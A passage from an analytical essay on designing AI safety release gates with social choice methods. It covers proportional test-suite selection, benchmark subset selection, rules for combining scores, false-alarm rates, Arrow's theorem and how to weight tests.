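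Justified representation is quite a weak standard. A suite of one specialist test, both consumer tests and the multilingual test would satisfy it, even though half the panel would get only a quarter of the places. Extended justified representation is a stronger version that gives larger groups a larger claim. The six specialists are twice the minimum size and agree on at least two tests, so at least one of them must have two approved tests in the suite. The standard guarantees this for only one member because in some elections it is impossible to satisfy every member of every such group.

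Places in a test suite also differ from seats on a council because, under an all-must-pass rule, a group with one test already has a veto. A second test covers another hazard but doesn't give the group a second vote. A group's first test is therefore much more valuable than its later ones, which is a reason to worry more about groups with no tests than about groups with slightly too few.

### Proportional approval voting

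Proportional approval voting, which the Danish scholar Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, uses this idea of diminishing returns. Each member gives a suite 1 point for the first test in it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The suite with the highest total wins.

| Suite with four places | Specialists | Consumer advocates | Language representatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
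| All four specialist tests | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Three specialist tests, one consumer test | 11 | 3 | 0 | 14 |
| Two specialist tests, one consumer test, multilingual | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Two specialist tests, both consumer tests | 9 | 4.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| One specialist test, both consumer tests, multilingual | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |

The specialists' four tests score 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 12.5. Two specialist tests, one consumer test and the multilingual test score 15, the maximum. A third specialist test would add only 2 points, while a first test for any group of three adds 3. The highest-scoring suite gives each group places in exact proportion to its size.

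Aziz and colleagues prove that proportional approval voting always provides extended justified representation. Computing the best suite can take a very long time when there are many tests, but with seven tests and four places there are only 35 possible suites.

The core is a still stronger guarantee. A suite is in the core if no group of voters could take its proportional share of the places and fill them in a way that every member of the group prefers. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) settled the main open question in the field by proving that such a suite always exists when voters cast approval ballots and every test takes up one place. It also gives a reasonably fast algorithm for finding one. The proof doesn't cover ballots on which voters can say how strongly they want each test, and Peters and colleagues give an example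 with six such voters in which no suite is in the core.

Once the tests have their real prices, proportional approval voting can deny a group tests that its share of the budget would cover. With $1.2 million and no limit on the number of tests, the winning suite scores 17 and uses the whole budget. It contains the cyber, automated AI research and loss of control tests, one consumer test and the multilingual test. The specialists make up half the panel, but their tests take $800,000, two-thirds of the budget. The consumer advocates make up a quarter of the panel and get only one of their two tests, although a quarter of the budget, $300,000, is exactly enough for both.

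The rule goes wrong because its scores don't depend on prices, which only determine which suites are affordable. Peters and colleagues prove that different point values can't fix this, because any rule that uses only voters' preferences and the set of affordable suites will treat some group unfairly.

### Equal shares

The method of equal shares deals with prices directly by dividing the budget among the panel members. Each member gets $100,000 of notional money to spend only on tests they approve. A test is affordable if its supporters together have enough money left to pay for it, and they split its cost as evenly as they can. At each step, the panel funds the affordable test with the lowest payment per supporter.

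| Step | Test | Each supporter pays | Each supporter has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of control | $33,333 | $66,667 |
| 2 | Cyber | $50,000 | $16,667 |
| 3 | Child safety | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | Fraud | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5 | Multilingual safety | $83,333 | $16,667 |

At step 2, cyber and automated AI research tie because they have the same price and the same supporters, so a tie-break decides which is selected. The five tests cost $1.05 million. The specialists have $100,000 left between them, too little for either of their remaining tests.

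Every group now has something, and both consumer tests are included. The payments also help explain the result. A language representative can see that she and two colleagues paid for the multilingual test, and a specialist can see what his $83,333 paid for. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, counts this transparency as one of the method's advantages.

One drawback is that the method leaves $150,000 unspent. That is a small amount here, but *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports that the method on its own spends only 45% of the budget on average in real city votes. Organisers therefore add a second stage. One common version slowly raises everyone's notional share and reruns the method until the result would cost more than the real budget. That doesn't help this panel, because automated AI research becomes affordable only when each member has $133,333,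 and by then the suite costs $1.35 million. No remaining test costs $150,000 or less, so the panel would have to save the money or spend it on repeating a test.

Equal shares has worked in practice for choosing city projects such as parks and playgrounds. The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use it, in 2023. An analysis on the method's own website, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, found that far fewer voters had no influence on the result than under the usual rule, and that the south of the municipality would otherwise have missed out. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) reports that in the Swiss city of Aarau, equal shares funded more projects with the same money and spread them more broadly across neighbourhoods and preferences. However, funding more projects with the same money usually means choosing cheaper ones, which may be bad for a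 safety suite even if it is good for a city's parks.

### The missing biology test

Equal shares left out the biology test, even though a pandemic could kill more people than fraud will. A security specialist could fairly object that a rule that drops this test because it is expensive should not be used to decide which tests gate a release.

Part of the problem is specific to this version of the method. The specialists' combined share is $600,000, which would pay for biology and loss of control. Replacing cyber with biology would bring the suite to $1.15 million, which is within the budget, and take nothing from the other groups. Biology was left out because the specialists approved all four of their tests equally and the method took the cheaper ones, not because of fairness between groups.

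The version that *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* describes for cities instead ranks projects by how many supporters can still pay their part, regardless of the project's cost. All four specialist tests would then tie at six supporters each, and biology would get in if the tie-break put it first. Choosing between the versions means deciding what an approval means. According to *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026), one standard reading is that a voter values each approved project at its cost. That makes some sense for a bridge and a bench, but a test can be expensive because it needs a laboratory, and its price is weak evidence of how many people the hazard could hurt.

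The more basic problem is that an approval ballot doesn't record severity. In a 2019 vote in Paris that Peters and colleagues mention, a €560,000 sports facility got 775 votes and €3,000 of materials for a school board game project got 670. Presumably few residents thought the two were worth about the same. Proportional approval voting has the same weakness. With four equal places, it gives the specialists two tests but doesn't determine which two, and only half the possible pairs include biology.

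Switching back to simple approval counting wouldn't solve this, because it doesn't account for severity either, and its results depend even more on who sits on the panel. Biology got funding under simple counting only because half the panel were security specialists. With six consumer advocates and three specialists, child safety and fraud would have been funded first.

It is also unclear whether groups should have shares at all here. Proportional rules suit a city because a park mostly benefits the people who live near it, whereas a biology test protects the consumer advocates as much as the specialists. If the members all want fewer deaths and injuries and disagree only about which hazards are likely, their disagreement is factual, and giving each side a share of the suite is a strange way to settle it. But the disagreement over child safety is probably also about how much weight to give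 to frequent, smaller harms. Proportionality seems right for that part of the choice, but it seems wrong to rely on it alone to protect against catastrophe.

### Three ways to take severity into account

The panel could require a fixed set of tests for the most severe hazards and choose only the rest by a proportional rule. Or it could let members give severe hazards more weight, or set money aside for each type of hazard. In the example, the results of these three options differ more than one might expect.

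| Remedy, with equal shares otherwise | Tests funded | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Loss of control, cyber, child safety, fraud, multilingual | $1.05 million |
| Biology is core, and all twelve members pay | Biology, loss of control, one consumer test | $750,000, with $450,000 still to allocate |
| Biology is core, and its supporters pay | Biology, loss of control, child safety, fraud, multilingual | $1.15 million |
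| Biology has 1.5 times the weight of any other test | Biology, loss of control, child safety, fraud, multilingual | $1.15 million |

**A fixed core** is the only one of the three that guarantees a place for biology. The panel has to take the core into account from the start, because adding biology to a finished suite would bring the cost to $1.45 million. *Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) makes a similar point about ranked ballots: organisers can't work out a proportional ranking first and impose their requirements afterwards. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (2023) defines proportionality under such requirements, for elections in which only certain sets of candidates may win.

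Who pays for the core matters a lot. If it comes out of the common budget, each member has $66,667 left. The three language representatives then have $200,000 between them and can't afford their $250,000 multilingual test. Whether it is funded depends on how the panel spends the leftover $450,000. If the panel funds the most popular remaining tests, a $300,000 specialist test and the second consumer test use up the money exactly, and the language representatives get nothing. If the panel first helps members who have no test, it funds the multilingual test.

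Charging the biology test to its supporters avoids this, but those six people then pay for everybody's protection and lose their cyber test. Paying for it from common funds seems fairer, as long as the panel also promises to spend any leftover funds on unrepresented members first.

A core can also grow until it uses the whole budget and leaves nothing to vote on. The leading companies' frameworks are already close to this, with short lists of catastrophic hazards and no budget for anything else. A panel could limit the core to, say, half the budget.

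**Severity weights** let members give each test a value instead of just approving it, a feature that Peters and colleagues built into equal shares. The method then funds the tests that offer the most value per dollar. Supporters pay in proportion to the value they assign, so a specialist who rates biology twice as highly as a colleague pays twice as much for it. In the example, biology replaces cyber once the specialists value it more than a third higher. Weights have the advantage of leaving the other groups' shares alone, but they are seriously limited because they don't give a test's supporters more money. If only three of the twelve members cared about biology, they would have $300,000 between them and could not fund a $400,000 test, however large their weights.

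**Earmarked funds** set a minimum or maximum on spending for each type of test. *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions* (2023) explains that cities find this useful because measures that favour particular groups of residents can be impractical or illegal, and limits on types of project are a reasonable substitute. The panel could reserve $600,000 for catastrophic hazards, $300,000 for consumer harms and $300,000 for languages. But it could then spend the $600,000 on cyber and automated AI research instead of biology and loss of control, so the earmark would not guarantee funding for the test that prompted it. An earmark for biology alone would be equivalent to a fixed core.

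Earmarks also work badly for tests that belong to two categories. Peters and colleagues make this objection to dividing a city's budget by district, since a project on the boundary loses the votes from one side. A test of dangerous biology requests in Swahili would have the same problem. Letting a test count towards several categories helps, but *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that finding the best allocation is then hard in general, though manageable with few categories.

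For a release gate, the best of these options seems to be a small core of tests paid for in common, with equal shares for the rest. This makes the judgment about severity public, so people can object to it. Specialists could then use weights to choose among their remaining tests.

### When tests represent other tests

A panel may start with 100 or more existing tests rather than seven candidates, and want a shorter set that gives much the same picture of the models. *Metritocracy*, a 2025 paper by Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, studies this problem. The voters are the tests, each of which ranks the same set of models, and the aim is to choose a few tests whose rankings represent all the others.

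They offer two definitions of "represent". The first, positional representation, ensures that the chosen tests reflect a model's good results in the full collection. The panel picks a group size, g. If a model finishes in the top r places on at least g tests in the full collection, it must also do so on at least one of the chosen tests. If it does so on at least 2g tests, it must do so on at least two of the chosen ones, and so on. This applies to every model and every value of r. With 100 tests and g = 10, a model that comes first on 23 tests must come first on at least two of the chosen ones. If it is in the top two on 76 tests, it must be in the top two on at least seven of the chosen ones.

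That definition allows a model to look much better on the chosen tests than on the full collection. Positional proportionality limits errors in both directions. For every model and every cutoff r, the share of chosen tests on which the model ranks in the top r must be within ε of the share in the full collection. If a model comes first on 20 of 100 tests and ε is 0.04, it must come first on between 16% and 24% of the chosen tests. When this condition holds, each model's average score on the chosen tests is within ε of its average on the full collection, under the Borda count or any other rule that awards points for places, with points scaled from 0 to 1.

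This small example shows why representation can take more tests than one would hope. Four tests rank six models, A to F, and the top three in each ranking are shown below.

| Place | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | B |
| Second | C | D | C | D |
| Third | E | F | F | E |

With g = 2, it takes three tests to represent these four. Model A needs test 1 or 2, B needs 3 or 4, C needs 1 or 3, D needs 2 or 4, E needs 1 or 4, and F needs 2 or 3. Any three tests satisfy all six models, but no pair does.

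The greedy algorithm in *Metritocracy* finds such a set in two stages:

1. It reads down the rankings from first place to last. Each time a model has appeared on g tests, it marks those tests as a group that needs a representative, and starts counting again for that model.
2. It picks the test that belongs to the most groups, crosses those groups off, and repeats until none are left.

In the example, it could start with test 1, which covers A, C and E. Test 2 then covers D and F, and either of the other tests covers B.

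For n tests and m models, positional representation always requires at least n/g tests, rounded down. The greedy algorithm never needs more than roughly (n/g) × (1 + ln m) tests, and no method could do much better in the worst case. For positional proportionality, ln(2m)/ε² tests are always enough, and some collections need that many, up to a constant factor. This number doesn't depend on n, so a very large collection needs no more tests than a moderately large one.

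For collections of realistic size, though, these guarantees are loose, so the case studies are more informative than the formulas. With 141 tests, 120 models and g = 10, the greedy bound is about 82 tests, while the minimum is 14. For positional proportionality, even with a fairly generous ε of 0.2, the guarantee is only that 137 of the 141 tests are enough.

| Collection | Full set of tests | What the tests rank | Existing short version |
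|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench, language model tasks | 141 | 120 model versions | 24 |
| HELM Classic, language model tests | 34 | 67 models | 7 |
| Cal Hospital Compare, patient safety measures | 50 | 282 hospitals | 12 |

In all three cases, Procaccia and colleagues found sets that were both smaller and more representative than the existing short version. They used the greedy algorithm for positional representation. For positional proportionality, they used integer programming, a slower method that searches for the smallest possible set. The comparison is a little unfair to the existing versions, which weren't designed to meet these definitions. The makers of HELM Lite, for example, never said directly that it was meant to represent HELM Classic.

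The hospital case may be the most useful one for a panel. Cal Hospital Compare says it chose its measures through an 18-month process involving many stakeholders, and that work is worth keeping. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding fewer than five measures to the existing 12 makes the set much more proportional. A panel could likewise choose its tests by discussion and then use an algorithm to suggest a few additions.

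### Why a short version inherits the gaps

Procaccia and colleagues warn that any bias in the full set of tests will carry over to the short version. If two of 100 tests are in Swahili and g is 10, those two are too few to form a group of ten on their own, and the short version may include neither. The short version also cannot cover a hazard that nobody has written a test for. Near-duplicate tests add weight to whatever they measure.

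This matters because the existing collections have large gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* concludes that current safety benchmarks mostly measure narrow, predefined behaviour of models in isolation, and that good scores on them can create a false sense of security. A mathematically representative sample of these benchmarks might make that worse, because people may take "representative" to mean that the sample reflects safety in the real world.

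Rankings also leave out information needed for a gate. Two tests can rank every model in the same order while measuring different things, such as whether a model helps with pathogens and how it handles conversations about suicide. The algorithm could drop one as redundant, and the next model might be the first to pass one and fail the other. Procaccia and colleagues say it is unclear how well a chosen subset will evaluate new models, which are almost the only models a release gate is applied to, and they recommend recomputing the subset from time to time. They also leave open what to do when some tests cost more than others, which was the panel's main difficulty.

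They offer a more general version in which the user defines the groups, for instance by language, by difficulty or by which expert supports which tests. The number of tests chosen from each group must be at least the group's size divided by g, rounded down. For the panel's seven tests with g = 2, this would require at least two specialist tests and one consumer test. It wouldn't require the multilingual test, because half of one rounds down to zero. Three people wanted that test, but the minimum depends on the number of tests in a group, not on how many people support them.

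*Metritocracy* is probably most useful after the panel has chosen its hazards. If the members decide to fund cyber testing and have 40 cyber tests to choose from, its algorithm can find a handful that rank models much as all 40 do. Because the algorithm is choosing only among cyber tests, it can't drop child safety tests in favor of cyber ones.

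## Combining several test results into one verdict

After a panel chooses its tests, it still needs a rule for combining the results into a yes or no on release. The rule treats each test result as a vote. The panel should choose it before the results come in, because common rules can give opposite verdicts on the same ordinary scores.

Two hypothetical models each have four safety scores out of 100, and the pass mark is 80. Model A scores 95 on biology, cyber and fraud but 40 on child safety. Model B scores 79 on all four.

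| Rule | Model A: 95, 95, 95, 40 | Model B: 79, 79, 79, 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 80 | Passes with 81.25 | Fails with 79 |
| Pass all four tests | Fails | Fails |
| Pass at least three of four | Passes | Fails |

The averaging rule releases the model that does badly with children and holds back the one that misses every mark by a single point.

### What each rule assumes

An average gives a point on every test the same weight. Model A has 15 points to spare on each of three tests, and those 45 points outweigh its 40-point shortfall on child safety. Rofin and colleagues question this kind of compensation. They link the average to utilitarian welfare, which is the sum of everyone's good, and contrast it with egalitarian welfare, which depends on whoever is worst off. Judging a model by its worst score is the egalitarian approach, and with a common pass mark, this is the same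 as requiring the model to pass every test.

One compromise is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, so low scores count for more. Model A gets 76.5 and fails, but it would pass with a child safety score of 50. The geometric mean therefore makes it harder, but still possible, for high scores to offset a low one. A panel could also require an average of 80 and at least 70 on every test. Scores of 95, 90, 85 and 72 would pass, but Model A would still fail.

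An average also depends on the scale used for each test. Suppose one model refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons and scores 70 on a fraud test, while another refuses 96% and scores 75. The second model has the higher average, 85.5 against 84.5, even though it helps with four times as many weapons requests.

An all-must-pass rule doesn't need a common scale, because each test can keep its own units and pass mark. It assumes that nothing can make up for a failure and that every pass mark is set correctly. A rule requiring at least three passes out of four also avoids the need for a common scale, but it treats all failures as interchangeable, so a model could score zero on child safety and still pass.

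Ranking rules use only the order of the models on each test, so they work even when one test counts refusals and another counts seconds. But they treat a near tie the same as a huge gap, and the top-ranked model may still be unsafe.

### How often a safe model fails

Under an all-must-pass rule, every extra test is another chance to block a safe model by mistake. Suppose each test wrongly fails a safe model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. A safe model then passes four tests with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, so the rule blocks it 18.5% of the time. With ten tests, the rule blocks it 40.1% of the time.

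Allowing a model to fail one test lowers those numbers, but it also makes a dangerous model more likely to pass. The last column below is for a model that is dangerous in only one way, when the relevant test catches that danger 90% of the time.

| Rule | Blocks a safe model | Blocks a model with one serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all 4 | 18.5% | 91.4% |
| Pass at least 3 of 4 | 1.4% | 12.9% |
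| Pass all 10 | 40.1% | 93.7% |
| Pass at least 9 of 10 | 8.6% | 34.0% |

The lenient rules rarely stop the dangerous model, because it usually fails only one test and these rules allow one failure. This is a strong argument against them if each test covers a different hazard.

Majority rules work much better when the tests all measure the same hazard. Suppose a panel has three biology tests, each of which fails 5% of safe models and passes 10% of dangerous ones. If a model must pass at least two, a safe model fails on biology 0.7% of the time and a dangerous one passes 2.8% of the time. The panel could do this for four hazards and require the model to pass on all four. That takes twelve tests but blocks a safe model only 2.9% of the time, compared with 46% if the model had to pass all twelve.

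These figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic. Several tests may use the same AI model to grade answers, or share a mistake in how the testers set up the model. If a common fault makes every test fail a safe model 3% of the time, and separate errors bring each test's total back to 5%, then requiring every test to pass blocks a safe model 10.8% of the time with four tests and 21.2% with ten. Both rates are lower than they would be with independent errors. But requiring a model to pass two of three tests on the same hazard now blocks a safe model 3.1% of the time, up from 0.7%. Backup tests therefore help much less if they share a grader with the test they are backing up.

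Retesting is the other common remedy. If a developer may repeat any failed test once and keep the second result, the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25% per test, and ten tests block a safe model only 2.5% of the time. But the dangerous model's chance of passing the test that should catch it also rises, from 10% to 19% with one retest and 27% with two, and with enough retests it is almost certain to pass. It is fairer to fix the number of runs in advance and use all of them, including the runs after a pass. Even then, repetition only reduces random error, so a test with wrong answers in its key will fail the same safe model every time.

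The 5% and 10% are assumptions, and real tests will differ. Outsiders would find it hard to calculate the true rates, because safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a margin of error, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*

A false alarm also does less harm if a failed test leads to a closer look, as it can at OpenAI, rather than an automatic refusal. A panel could therefore tolerate many false alarms in a first round, as long as the second-round reviewers don't get used to approving models without checking them carefully.

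### When the standard is another model

So far each test has had a fixed pass mark. Some gates use a comparison instead, such as "no worse than our last release" or "no worse than what rivals have released". The competitor clauses in the companies' safety frameworks partly work this way.

Suppose a company releases an update if it beats the previous version on most of its tests. The scores below are invented.

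| Version | Biology | Fraud | Child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| First update | 91 | 91 | 80 |
| Second update | 92 | 81 | 81 |
| Third update | 82 | 82 | 82 |

Each update scores higher than the previous version on two of the three tests, but after three updates the model scores eight points lower on all three. Requiring a score of at least 85 on each test would have stopped the first update.

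In a majority cycle, each version beats the previous one on most measures, and the original beats the last. The formal logic results from the first section contain such a cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A company that followed the majority could keep switching among these three models forever, with each switch counting as an improvement.

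Requiring an update to be no worse on *every* test prevents the decline, but it is very strict. If scores never tie, an update exactly as safe as its predecessor has a 50% chance of passing each test, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent tests. The company would have to allow some tolerance, but a tolerance of two points per release lets a score fall by ten points over five releases.

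### Arrow's theorem

It would be nice to find a cleverer ranking rule without such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule avoids all of them. Suppose there is a finite number of voters and there are more than two options. Then no rule for turning the voters' rankings into one collective ranking meets all five of these conditions, which follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) with tests as voters and models as options:

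1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the outcome is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every test ranks X strictly above Y, so does the outcome.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no single test whose strict rankings the outcome always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every test orders X and Y the same way in two sets of rankings, the outcome orders X and Y the same way in both.

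Each condition sounds mild, and any four of them are easy enough to meet. Every ranking rule has to give up at least one.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority of tests, pair by pair | Social ordering, because of cycles |
| Borda count, average rank or win rate | Independence |
| Ranked pairs | Independence |
| Biology first, with other tests only breaking ties | Non-dictatorship |
| The newest model always comes first | Weak Pareto |
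| Majority, used only when the rankings fit a suitable pattern | Unrestricted domain |

The rule "no worse on every test" gives up part of social ordering because it leaves many pairs of models unranked. Treating those pairs as ties doesn't produce a proper ranking, since X can tie with Y and Y with Z while X is clearly better than Z. Accepting such ties doesn't open up many other rules. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if strict preferences must still be consistent and the other four conditions hold, some group of voters always has vetoes. The outcome puts X above Y whenever the whole group does, and never against the strict ranking of anyone in the group. A company that wants to keep the other conditions therefore ends up with either a dictator or a set of tests that can each stop one model from being ranked above another.

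Arrow's theorem matters much less when each test has a fixed pass mark. Whether a model scores above 80 on a fraud test doesn't depend on which other models exist, so adding or removing a rival can't change the verdict. The theorem assumes that each voter supplies only a ranking, but a pass or a fail is a grade, which carries more information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes grades as one way around the theorem. With an odd number of voters, ordering the options by their median grade meets all five conditions once they are restated for grades. Ordering them by their lowest grade does too, and the simplest version of that rule is to require a model to pass every test.

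Combining grades assumes that a pass in biology and a pass in fraud mean something comparable, which depends on where people set the cutoffs. If the cutoffs depend on other models' results, as they do for most of AILuminate's grades, a model's grade can change even when its own results stay the same.

### How often the trouble appears

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM MMLU, a collection of results for 23 language models on questions in 57 subjects, and found at least one in 51 of the subjects. For each subject, they tried every set of three measures from a list of six that included accuracy, running time and length, and they counted the subject if any three models formed a cycle. The result shows that a search this broad nearly always finds a cycle, but it doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic.

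Results were much better when the models and measures were fixed in advance. Across 83 small groups of models and 42 sets of measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. Consistency depended heavily on the measures. The majority ranking was always consistent with three versions of accuracy, but only 80.8% of the time with one accuracy measure and two of efficiency.

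The reversals described in the first section, where adding one model changed the order of two others in 44 of 57 subjects, came from averaging ranks. Majority voting between pairs can't produce them, so its only problem is cycles. Gordienko and colleagues prove that these disappear under any of three conditions:

- The models fit on a line, such as from small to large, and each measure has one favourite point on it, with models getting worse in both directions. This works for an odd number of measures.
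- Any set of models splits into two parts, and each measure puts one part entirely above the other. The measures can disagree about which part is better. This also needs an odd number.
- Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

On questions about human ageing, for example, the newer of two GPT-4 versions was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The older GPT-4 was in the middle of the line and beat each of the others on two of the three measures. For 46.5% of the combinations, at least one of the three conditions held in all 57 subjects.

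If none of them holds, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether the majority ranking is consistent anyway, and then whether one model beats all the others. If not, they take the smallest group of models that all beat everything outside it, and choose among them according to the purpose of the comparison. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine learning platform, comparing seven older kinds of program on accuracy and speed. Forty datasets had a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and in 18 of the remaining 19 the group was smaller than the full seven.

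None of these measures concerns safety, and the language models date from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so whether safety tests behave similarly is a guess. Three tests of jailbreak resistance probably agree with each other about as well as three versions of accuracy do. A test of dangerous answers and a test of needless refusals probably conflict, as accuracy and speed do, because a model can improve on the first by refusing more.

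### Diversity against stability

When Rofin and colleagues applied Vote'n'Rank to the language benchmark GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places among 30 entries, depending on the voting rule. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system, Voting-as-Evaluation, and compares voting rules by their guarantees. One guarantee is that a model that comes first in two separate test suites also comes first when the suites are combined, which would be useful if two governments each ran their own tests. Another is that a model that beats every other model head to head comes first. No rule can guarantee both without using randomness.

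Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which meets both by giving each model a probability of winning. A random draw may be fine for research, but it would be hard to defend as a reason to release a model. They also show that near-copies distort Elo ratings, a chess rating system often used to compare language models. In their example, model A beats model C 90% of the time, but after ten copies of a third model are added, the ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

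Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how fragile rankings that combine several tasks are. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that rank models by how often they beat other models. A benchmark is diverse if its tasks rank models differently. It is unstable if the overall ranking can change even when the order of models on each task stays the same.

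For benchmarks that average scores, the researchers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which pulls all the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order. They then searched for the combination of these changes that altered the final ranking most. Diversity and instability rose together almost linearly, with a correlation of 0.96. On OpenLLM, the most diverse of the seven benchmarks, one model moved about 85 places out of a possible 99. For benchmarks that rank models by wins, the researchers added weaker models to the top fifth. In more than half of those benchmarks, at least one top model moved at least half the possible distance.

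These are worst cases. Making a task's answers random has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the task's weight, and Zhang and Hardt allowed weights to fall to a hundredth or less of their original size, which few people would call an irrelevant change to the averages. But when they kept at least half of each task's answers intact, some model on OpenLLM still moved about 45 places.

The proportional suite recommended in the previous section is diverse on purpose. The more hazards it covers, the less anyone should trust a single overall ranking of models from it. The panel could make the ranking stable by choosing tests that all rank models the same way, but then most of the tests would be a waste of money. Separate pass marks avoid this problem because they don't require the tests to produce the same ranking.

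### What a test's weight should depend on

If a panel does average some of its results, it has to choose weights, even if it makes them equal. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) shows what equal weights encourage developers to do. In the paper's model, someone publishes a score with a weight on each test question, and an AI lab then decides where to direct its effort to raise the score. The lab dislikes both the effort and the risk that it won't raise the score.

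With a single question, the mathematics is short. Let *v* be the question's weight, *w* its value to society, *x* how easily the lab can improve on it, *s* the variance of the result, and *r* the lab's dislike of risk. The lab's best response is to improve by *xv*. Society gains *wxv*, the effort costs *xv*²/2, and the risk costs *rsv*²/2. The weight that makes the gain minus both costs as large as possible is

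*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*).

The table applies this to three invented tests with equal value to society, and with *r* set to 1.

| Test | Value (*w*) | Improvability (*x*) | Variance (*s*) | Best weight (*v*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, with steady results | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Child safety, with noisy results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Biology, noisy and hard to improve | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |

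Haupt and colleagues then estimated value, cost of improvement and noise separately for a standard set of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions. They based value on a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Every mathematics question was valued less than at least one general-knowledge question, both for taking over tasks and for helping with them. Half of the questions were cheapest to improve by training on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For the 14% that were cheapest to improve through more basic training, the median was $250,000. Weighting all questions equally would therefore encourage labs to work on those that are cheap to improve. HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, had about three times as much noise as the exam questions in MMLU after an adjustment for difficulty.

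They did not calculate a final set of weights. Their measure of value counts only workers' preferences and leaves out harm to anyone else. Their models were tiny by current standards, and none of the questions tested safety.

Value and variance suit a release gate fairly well. A noisy test deserves less trust, though for a serious hazard it would be better to run the test more times than to give it less weight. Improvability is more doubtful. Giving a hopeless task less weight makes sense if the only aim is to direct effort, but a gate also exists to stop a release, and a danger that nobody knows how to fix is a better reason to stop than one that a week of training would remove. The formula would give the biology test the lowest weight of the three because the danger it measures is hard to fix, which is actually a reason to give it more weight.

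The value of a safety test should depend on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* finds that most tests provide neither. Of the 210 benchmarks it reviews, 79% rely mainly or only on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A 5% failure rate on a list of prompts also doesn't mean a 5% chance of harm, because it leaves out how often people send such prompts.

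Two identical test scores can correspond to very different amounts of expected damage. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of fraud requests and 5% of malware requests. Each month it receives 100,000 fraud requests, and a harmful answer causes $200 of damage on average. It receives only 200 malware requests, but a harmful answer causes $500,000 of damage on average. The expected monthly damage is $1 million from fraud and $5 million from malware. For rare catastrophes, however, the number of requests and the damage per harmful answer are mostly guesses, and treating them as precise could do more harm than simply requiring the model to pass every test.

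### Stated and effective weights

A test's stated weight, the number in the formula, can differ greatly from its effective weight, which is how much the test moves the result. Suppose a fraud test and a weapons test each count for half. If models' fraud scores range from 50 to 90 and their weapons scores from 96 to 99, fraud can move the average by 20 points and weapons by only 1.5. Zhang and Hardt warn that differences in scale can let one task dominate an average in this way, which makes it close to a dictator.

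Dividing each score by its spread across models equalises the tests' influence on the verdict, but the spread depends on which models are compared, so adding another model can change the result. A fixed scale with agreed points for "unacceptable" and "as good as we need" avoids this.

A plain average also gives more weight to hazards with more tests. If there are five cyber tests and one fraud test, cyber gets five-sixths of the weight, even if nobody intended that. Rofin and colleagues suggest giving each hazard group the same weight and dividing it equally among the group's tests. Someone still has to choose the groups, and that choice affects the weights. Suicide, for example, gets much more weight as its own hazard than as one of six consumer harms.

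An all-must-pass rule has no stated weights, but in effect it weights some tests more than others. A test that every model passes easily never changes a verdict, while a hard test may decide all of them.

Setting the weights involves the same mix of facts and values as choosing the tests. The people affected, or their representatives, should decide how many defrauded pensioners count as much as one suicide. The developer should not, especially after seeing the scores. Model A from the start of this section passes if child safety is weighted below about 27% and fails if it is weighted higher, and a developer that knows the scores could find a plausible argument for 25%, which would let the model pass.

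Whoever sets the weights should also see the effective weights. A panel could ask the developer to recalculate the verdicts on its last few releases, leaving out one test at a time. This would show whether a test with a quarter of the stated weight had changed any of them.

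## Setting the thresholds

The pass mark of 80 in the previous section's examples was arbitrary. At a real release gate, somebody has to choose the number, and choosing it well involves three separate judgments: how much harm to tolerate, how capable a model must be to cause more than that, and which test score would indicate that capability.

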